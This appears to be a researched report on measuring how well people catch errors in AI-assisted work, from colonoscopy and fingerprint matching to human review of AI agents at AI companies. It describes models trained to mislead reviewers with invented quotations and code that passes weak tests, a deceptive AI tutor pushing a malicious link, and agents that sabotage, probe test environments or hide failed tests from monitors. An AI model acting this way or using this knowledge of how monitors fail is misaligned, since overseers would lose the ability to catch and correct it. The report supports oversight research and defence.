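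However, the experiment doesn't show that examiners learned this habit from the software. Dror and Wertheim cite research in which people preferred the first option even when the order was random. Examiners may also tire as they work down a list. In another part of the research, the team changed the similarity scores that the software displays beside each candidate, and this had no effect on the examiners. If they were deferring to the software's judgment, the scores would probably have influenced them too. A comparison with lists that examiners knew to be in random order would have helped separate these explanations.

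Better searches create another difficulty, which the experiment didn't test. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that a larger database is more likely to contain a very similar print from the wrong person. Suppose one finger in ten million resembles a given mark closely enough to fool an examiner. A database of a million prints will usually contain no such look-alike, while one of 50 million will contain about five. Dror and Wertheim cite the Madrid bombing investigation, in which examiners wrongly identified a man whose print was remarkably similar to the bomber's. The software found such a close look-alike only because it could search tens of millions of prints. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners may need to demand more similarity from candidates found in large searches.

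### Endoscopists after AI arrived

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors become worse at finding adenomas on their own once they are used to the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on this question. The Polish study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after.

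| | Colonoscopies without AI | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The first interval is almost exactly what you get by treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. But only 19 doctors performed them, so the real uncertainty is greater if some doctors changed much more than others.

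Nobody randomly assigned doctors or clinics to get the AI in this observational study. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists three other possible explanations for the fall: a trend that was already under way, a seasonal difference and a change in the kinds of patients who came. The review treats the fall as an early signal of possible deskilling, which seems about right.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill

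In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial included 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Before the trial, six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

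Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This count is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

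The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software on, while the experienced doctors did not. Once the software was gone, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start.

The trial suggests that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely for these doctors, but it does not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced endoscopists, who are the better comparison, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so two or three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

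The trial also had no comparison group, but it included a period with AI between the two periods without it. The Polish doctors, by contrast, worked in clinics that had only just started using the software. Unaided detection may dip while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once the AI is gone, but neither study tested this.

The less experienced doctors' results also show that pooled rates can mislead. Their pooled detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% between the first and last periods, but after adjustment there was almost no difference (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, and all three had below-average detection rates in that period. If each doctor had performed the same share of colonoscopies as in the first period, the group's rate in the last period would have been about 30%, slightly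 lower than in the first.

### What the detection rate leaves open

Detection rates depend on the patients as well as on how well the doctor searches. In the first two periods of the Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. They found polyps of this size in 34% of men and 27% of women, and more often in older patients.

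If 15 of every 100 colonoscopies at a clinic shifted from surveillance patients to patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the clinic's overall rate would fall by about six points, as much as in Poland, even if its doctors were as good as before. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15% between the first and last periods, a change nearly as large. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

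As with override counts, we can't tell from the detection rates whether the doctors got worse, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. If 40% of the Polish patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors' catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. But if that share fell from 40% to about 32%, the catch rate didn't change.

A clinic could build a known-answer set by recording colonoscopies and having several experts agree on where the polyps are. Its doctors would review the same clips before the software arrives and again a year later, so a change in the share of polyps they catch could not come from a change in patients. But the clips would not test how well a doctor steers the camera, and a doctor with failing technique may never bring a polyp into view. The doctors would also know they were being tested, which they would not if the cases were seeded into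 their routine work.

### Whether better AI erodes more skill

Even if using AI costs doctors some of their skill, it doesn't follow that a more accurate AI costs them more. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a theoretical paper about keeping people able to take over from AI, gives a reason why it might. In its model, skill grows when people work on cases that the AI would get wrong, and fades when they leave cases to the AI. With p as the AI's failure rate, φ as the speed of learning and γ as the speed of forgetting, the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

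h = γ / (φp + γ)

If skill grows and fades at the same speed, people must work on 83% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, and on 98% when it fails 2% of the time. In its radiology example, the paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from the AI.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI would get right. In the paper's relaxed version, each of those cases teaches a fraction κ of what a failure teaches, and the required share still rises with reliability for any κ below 1. But the rise can be very small, and in the same example with κ at one half, the required share goes from 62.5% to only 66%. An endoscopist who finds a polyp unaided probably gets useful practice whether or not the software would have found it too, so κ may be close to 1 in that job.

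Of the three studies, only Dell'Acqua's measured how professionals respond to a more accurate system, and the people given the 85% AI had never worked with the 75% one. Dror and colleagues changed the order of the candidates but not the quality of the search. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors performed without the software before and after it was introduced, not how they responded to a better version.

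## Reviewers checking answers and code written by language models

In the simulator, a missed fault looked the same no matter how reliable the automation was, but a language model's errors can change from one version to the next. An early version may contradict itself halfway through an answer, which a reviewer can notice without knowing the subject. A later version may give the same wrong answer in clear prose, with a quotation to support it, so the reviewer has to check the quotation.

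A 2024 experiment compared how well people review two versions of the same model. Three papers from 2026 count the errors that people missed at a single point in time. They help explain why reviewers miss errors, but they don't show whether reviewers miss more as a system improves.

### The same wrong answers, argued better

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's errors harder to catch. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This should improve the outputs, but a model can also raise its score by making its errors harder for people to notice.

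In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and several people with no time limit had already established the right answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now old. Llama 2, from 2023, answered the questions, and DeepSeek-Coder, from 2024, wrote the programs.

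For the questions, Wen and colleagues used one reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories and another that imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

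The 35 people who judged the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the story and had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on inputs of their choice. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

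| Task and reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The catch rates cover only questions and problems that both versions got wrong. An answer of "unsure" counts as a catch, so evaluators positively identified fewer errors than these rates suggest. The columns for wrong judgments include both correct and incorrect outputs.

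The question-answering results isolate the effect of persuasion well. Each question had only two possible answers, so when both versions were wrong, they must have picked the same answer, and only their arguments differed. The sample contained about 100 such questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 24 percentage points.

A greater willingness to approve cannot explain the whole decline. About half of the model's answers were correct, so if evaluators had only become more willing to approve, their gains on correct answers would have offset much of their losses on wrong ones. But in the first row of the table, their wrong judgments rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. In the second row, wrong judgments rose by only seven points while the catch rate fell by more than 23, so willingness to approve probably played a larger part there.

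The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A company that tracked only review times would not have noticed a problem.

Before training, the model's arguments often supported both answers at once or cited irrelevant text. After training, they contained made-up statistics and quotations that fitted its answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one pair of faulty programs, evaluators easily found the mistake in the original model's version, which passed 58% of the full set of tests. The trained model's version passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set.

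However, training hardly changed how often the model was right, so the experiment shows what happens when a model becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, which isn't quite the same as improving.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing how reviewers do as a model improves. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct, then had people evaluate their answers to 160 questions. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted their errors rose much less than it had with the original training. What developers train a model to do may therefore affect reviewers more than how accurate the model becomes. But on the questions, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing. Errors could be harder to catch in a commercial model that is also trained to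 explain itself well.

### Objections to the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was unrealistic. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could only reward answers for sounding right.

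A model in that position has little chance of learning to be accurate but can still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

They then repeated the training with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in whole stories. They also gave the stories to the reward model and let the main model reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% under the original conditions. The new model learned little when they withheld the full stories again. They tried this only with the general-preference reward and did not repeat the human evaluation.

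Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that other companies probably also train on shortened texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to read a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

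The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about reviewers much less, because they had access to the story and still caught fewer errors when the arguments were better.

It also leaves open whether people would catch a smaller share of a model's errors if the model had really improved. The retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and Chandna and colleagues did not test whether people noticed these errors. Suppose errors fell from 51 to 28 per 100 answers, while the catch rate fell from 53% to 30%, as it did in Wen's experiment. Reviewers would miss about 20 errors per 100 answers instead of 24, a drop of only about four, even though the model made 23 fewer errors.

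### Confident reviewers of faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps and returns the finished result. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code contained a silent defect, which violated a task requirement but passed the automated checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

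Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each one.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
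| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In nearly all cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, but often not the kind that could reveal the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A count of logged tests would give these checks equal weight.

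Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they did fix it.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that slower checking finds more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably showed who had found a defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

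Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks targeted a requirement of the task. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Learning about missed errors may therefore help reviewers, but it can also alert them that they are being tested.

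Visible failures may also keep reviewers alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern holds, a better agent could make reviewers less alert because it visibly fails less often. But only six people had the intervening task, and Dissanayake and colleagues consider the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

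The study also shows that a catch rate depends heavily on which cases and reviewers a test includes. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

### An interface that made people faster and more confident

Reviewers might do better if the software made the relevant evidence easier to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that operates a web browser and displays a log of its steps. They ran three studies with 12 participants each.

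The first study used the existing display. Participants gave the agent several tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In one pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the log. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

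Some participants changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, and one noticed an error but found it acceptable. Tasks like these make poor known-answer cases unless the tester decides in advance what a correct result must contain.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A summary that makes the process look orderly can therefore cause reviewers to miss a mistake in one of the steps.

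For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent's answer when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

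Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have judged the interface a clear success. The study compared displays rather than versions of the agent, so it does not show how reviewers respond as the agent improves.

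### When only uncertain items reach people

An organisation that can't check all of a system's output might send reviewers only the items with the lowest system confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined whether people improve the results when items are selected this way. The questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deceptive AI assistants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the participants were laypeople.

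The final test consisted of 122 of the items on which the AI was least confident. One group answered them without help. Another saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Right without help | Right with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 46 items the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 items the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by ten points overall (last row), putting people slightly ahead of the AI, which was right on 37.7% of the items. But about two-thirds of the gain came from items the AI got right, where people only had to accept its answer. The 5.3-point gain on the items it got wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.21), though the data are also compatible with a gain of up to 13 points.

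Participants adopted an AI suggestion on 77% of the items the AI got right and on 61% of those it got wrong. They could tell the two apart, but not well. Participants had to find the right answer rather than just notice that the AI's was wrong, so the accuracy figures are not catch rates. Experts might do much better, since some of the items were graduate-level science questions.

Xu and colleagues' full test had 952 items, and the AI got about 296 of them wrong. The 122 least certain items contained only 76 of those errors, or about a quarter. People who reviewed only those items would have let the other 220 through, even if they caught every error they saw.

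This approach works only as well as the AI's confidence predicts its errors. On the items about deceptive assistants, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation that scores its reviewers only on the items it sends them learns nothing about errors the AI makes confidently.

On the other hand, sending people the least certain items makes errors more common in their queue. The AI was wrong on 62% of those items, compared with 31% of the full test. An organisation that kept doing this as its system improved might partly avoid the problem of rare errors. But its queue would change with each version, so the catch rate might fall only because reviewers were getting harder items.

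### AI critics and other help for reviewers

Reviewers can also use an AI critic, a model that points out possible errors in another model's output. A critic could read all of a long document, or try hundreds of test inputs in the time a person takes to try three, so reviewers might catch more errors even as the errors became subtler.

How much a critic adds depends on how many errors it finds that the reviewer would miss. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 50% of errors, a critic flags 60%, and the reviewer acts on every correct flag. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 80%. If the critic's 60% includes everything the reviewer would have caught, they catch only 60%. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, in which case the critic would fail on the same cases as the system.

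Wen and colleagues discuss several kinds of AI help, including critiques, AI-generated tests and debates between models. They cite, among other papers, McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They note that most research of this kind, with at least one exception, had not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors.

Wen et al.'s results are a reason for caution about tests with planted bugs. They tested a probe, a detector that looks for signs of faulty output in a model's internal activity, and it did little better than guessing on the faulty programs that arose from their own training. In earlier work, a probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A critic is a different tool, but it could have the same weakness, because testers may plant the kinds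 of bugs it finds easily while the system makes other kinds.

Some of the programmers in Dissanayake's study had the coding agent check its own work. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues see some value in this, but how much depends on whether people understand what the tests cover and leave out. A general request to check the code might not expose the missing refunds.

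Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each item into smaller questions. The AI answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. On the items that the AI had got wrong, this improved people's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The method did worst on deceptive assistants, where every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

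An organisation could test whether a critic helps by giving reviewers comparable known-answer cases with and without it, and recording false alarms as well as the errors they catch. It would need to score reviewers separately on the errors the critic misses, for the same reason that an airport would score screeners separately on the bombs its detector leaves unmarked.

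## AI agents at AI companies: what people review, and proposals to test them

AI companies already use critics of this kind to monitor their own AI agents. The agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and other models check the records for signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to exceed permissions. People review only a tiny part of the agents' work.

Review generally happens in three steps. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the record of what an agent did on a task (its trajectory, or transcript) and flags anything that looks harmful. Other software discards the flags that look like false alarms and summarises the rest. A person then decides whether there is a real problem and what to do about it.

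Sometimes the software acts before a person reviews the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to probe or escape one of the company's test environments, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses such an alert does less immediate harm than one who wrongly dismisses a flag about an agent that is still running.

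### Fifty trajectories a week

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compiled what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about this review. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The table separates the companies' own figures from those Apollo's team inferred.

| Company | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 100,000 transcripts flagged a week | Reported |
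| Anthropic | One or two flags per 1,000 transcripts | Reported |
| Anthropic | About 50 trajectories a week reviewed by people | Reported |
| Anthropic | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | Inferred |
| Anthropic | 0.00005% to 0.0001% of transcripts reviewed by people | Inferred |
| OpenAI | 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding trajectories escalated for review | Inferred |

Anthropic has not published its total number of transcripts. But if 100,000 flags are one or two in every thousand, the total is 50 to 100 million a week, and people review at most one in a million. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, also gives 50 as the number of transcripts people review. It adds that the reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if the systems try to.

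The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform, while OpenAI's cover coding agents and count escalations. Both sets of figures also leave out much of the checking that people do. For example, engineers may read an agent's code before merging it, although Anthropic has warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues' summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity therefore refers to dedicated safety review.

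Reviewing only a small share can be enough, depending on how many of the serious cases the monitor and filters pass on. Fifty reviews a week may be plenty if they pass on every serious case, but even 5,000 would not be enough if they lose most of them.

Response times have similar limits, because a reviewer who responds quickly can still reach the wrong verdict. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. These delays matter because the agent can keep working in the meantime. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

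They also warn that clearing 5,000 flags from a single incident could take years at 50 reviews a week. It would take about 100 weeks if people read every flag. But Anthropic's software already cuts about 100,000 flags a week to 50, so a backlog that large would build up only if most of the new flags passed the filters.

### How filtering changes the reviewers' task

Filtering affects how common real problems are in the reviewers' queue, and therefore how many of them reviewers are likely to miss. Suppose 10 of the 50 trajectories that people read each week contain a real problem. If the agents improve until problems are ten times rarer, and the software still sends reviewers 50 trajectories, only one will contain a problem, and prevalence will fall from 20% to 2%. If the software sends only the five most suspicious trajectories instead, prevalence could stay at 20%.

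An AI company has some control over how often its reviewers see a real problem, whereas a hospital can't choose how many of its patients have cancer. Better monitors also raise the share of real problems in the review queue by removing more false alarms. So it is unclear whether reviewers at AI companies will see real problems less often as the technology improves.

Reviewers also depend on the summaries. If a summary leaves out the step in which an agent hid a failed test, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't catch it. The catch rate could therefore fall because the summaries got worse, even if the reviewers were as good as before.

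### Planting flaws in the agents' work

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They cite airport screening as one precedent.

Apollo has run tests like this on automated reviewers, seeding failures of varying severity into real trajectories to find out what Anthropic's and OpenAI's software missed. But in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no comparable published test of the people who review the flags. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. A company may have run such a test without publishing it.

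The proposed miss rate would be a good measure of the whole chain, but it would not show whether the people in it were getting worse. Let c be the share of activity that the monitor covers, m the share of flaws it flags there, f the share of those flags that the filters pass on, and h the share of the remaining flaws that people catch. If nobody notices the flaws in any other way, the share that gets through is

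1 − c × m × f × h

In this invented example, the monitor improves while the reviewers get worse.

| | Coverage (c) | Monitor (m) | Filters (f) | People (h) | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 95% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 38% |
| Second year | 95% | 95% | 90% | 76% | 38% |

The reviewers' miss rate has risen from 10% to 24%, but the overall figure is the same. A company could detect the decline by recording the stage at which each planted flaw was missed, and by placing some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. Pistillo and colleagues say they want to focus on human reviewers, so this breakdown seems essential to their proposal.

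The company would also need a false alarm rate, so some of the test cases should be harmless trajectories that look suspicious.

Apollo's other proposal covers decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run, release a model or weaken the monitoring of agents. The company would give the decision-makers deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many they overrode. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option anyway, or whether it was the worse one.

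Testing these decisions would be harder than testing the review of flags. A company may make only a few such decisions a year, and experts can disagree about whether a research plan is flawed. The tester would need proposals with flaws that experts would agree on, such as a request to release a model based on safety tests of a different version. The tester would also need sound proposals, to measure false alarms.

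In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also recommend tracking how many seeded errors reviewers detect. They want to expose "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer formally takes part but cannot in practice judge independently. The paper is a perspective piece and contains no measurements.

### Counting defects that come to light

A company could instead track the real defects in its agents' work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 14 metrics for AI companies that automate their research. For a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments, the company would record what kind of human review each one received and how much AI helped with the review. It would also log every defect, how serious it was, and whether someone found it during review, after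 review or once the output was in use.

This metric has the advantage of using the agents' own mistakes, but it leaves out the defects that nobody finds. If reviewers catch a share H of all defects, and people later discover a share L of those that the reviewers missed, then the reviewers' share of the known defects is

H / (H + (1 − H) × L)

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of defects, and 20% of the rest are discovered later. The apparent catch rate, calculated from the defects in the company's records, will be 83%. If the defects then become subtler, so that reviewers catch 40% and only 10% of the rest are discovered later, the apparent catch rate rises to 87%.

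The number of known defects is ambiguous too. Chan and colleagues suggest that more frequent defects would indicate a growing gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. But the number of known defects, like the number of overrides, rises when reviewers catch more. Comparing outputs that received different levels of review doesn't fully solve this, because companies may review their riskiest code most closely.

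Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on later testing and monitoring, which may be worse at catching AI errors than human errors. A company could reduce this weakness by having experts thoroughly re-examine a random sample of approved outputs, though this would take a lot of expert time if defects were rare.

Another of their metrics is closer to Apollo's proposal. Testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results, then measure how much of this the company's oversight detected. They would run the test in an isolated copy of the company's working environment to prevent real harm. The test could include human reviewers, but if they knew they were working in a test environment, it would be an announced test.

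### Testing reviewers without the machine

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes periodically testing how many seeded faults reviewers can catch unaided. The paper is about software security when AI writes, defends and tests the code, and it offers a framework rather than an experiment. Testing reviewers unaided could reveal the kind of skill loss that researchers looked for in endoscopists.

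However, such a test would miss reviewers who still had the skill but had stopped using it. An engineer might find a backdoor in an exam, then approve the same code at work because a monitor had marked it as safe. Ghanem therefore adds a second indicator, the catch rate on seeded faults over time, to check whether reviewers stay vigilant. Comparing the two could help a company decide between retraining its reviewers and changing how they work. If the catch rate fell while the unaided score held steady, and both tests used equally hard faults, lost skill would be an unlikely explanation.

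Ghanem also suggests comparing the reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is catching none of them. But matching rates would not prove that the reviewer overrode the right outputs.

Another limitation of planted flaws is that reviewers may miss a larger share of the AI's own mistakes than of the planted ones. Suppose half of an agent's code changes are simple and half are complex. The agent makes a mistake in 2% of the simple changes, and reviewers miss 10% of those mistakes. It makes a mistake in 18% of the complex changes, and reviewers miss half of those. If testers plant equal numbers of flaws in simple and complex changes, reviewers will miss 30% of the planted flaws. But nine in ten of the agent's own mistakes are in complex changes, so reviewers miss 46% of its mistakes overall.

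Ghanem expresses this with a model from research on software failures:

share of outputs with a missed flaw = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the flaw rate and the miss rate rise and fall together. In the example, they average 10% and 30%, so flaws would get through in 3% of changes if the two rates were unrelated. The covariance adds 1.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.6%. Dividing 4.6% by 3% gives a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean reviewers caught the agent's own flaws as often as the planted ones.

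This matters when the agent improves. If the next version makes no mistakes in simple changes, all its remaining mistakes will be in complex ones, and reviewers will miss 50% of them. They will still miss 30% of the planted flaws. A refreshed set, drawn from the new version's own errors, would reveal the higher miss rate.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the UK regulator's guidance requires organisations to measure their reviewers' catch rate. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. Ghanem notes that the system must also enable these people to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A developer might use seeded cases to show that the oversight works, but Article 14 does not require them or set a minimum score.

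An amending law has also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after those dates, Article 14 would not ordinarily apply to coding agents inside an AI company, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI in regulated products.

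In the UK, the "mystery shopping" exercises that the ICO suggests could produce a catch rate, but they are optional.

US law requires more of clinical laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rule that laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside their patients' samples, or face sanctions. The resulting score covers a laboratory's staff and machines together, much like a miss rate for the whole review chain. Staff are not told the right result, but they may still know which samples are tests and handle them with extra care. Of the rules discussed here, the European ones for airport screeners come closest to requiring a catch rate for individual people.

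Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws on advanced AI mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their research and review they have handed to agents. They want a US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly draft a reporting standard. Companies could then include this information in the safety reports that state laws call for, or give it to the government in confidence.

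### Cost, secrecy and recognisable tests

Preparing seeded trajectories would take relatively little staff time because the review queue is so small. If Anthropic added five a week to the 50 that people already review, it would need 260 a year. Even at a full day each, that would be roughly one full-time job at a company that runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time. Tracking real defects could take more work. Chan and colleagues rate it as the most demanding of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same output.

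Planting flaws could also cause real harm. A backdoor that everyone missed could end up in a working product, so the company must be able to remove it whatever the reviewers decide.

Companies have better reasons to keep the details secret. A breakdown by type of flaw would show attackers which types tend to get past review. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from its public risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and rotating them.

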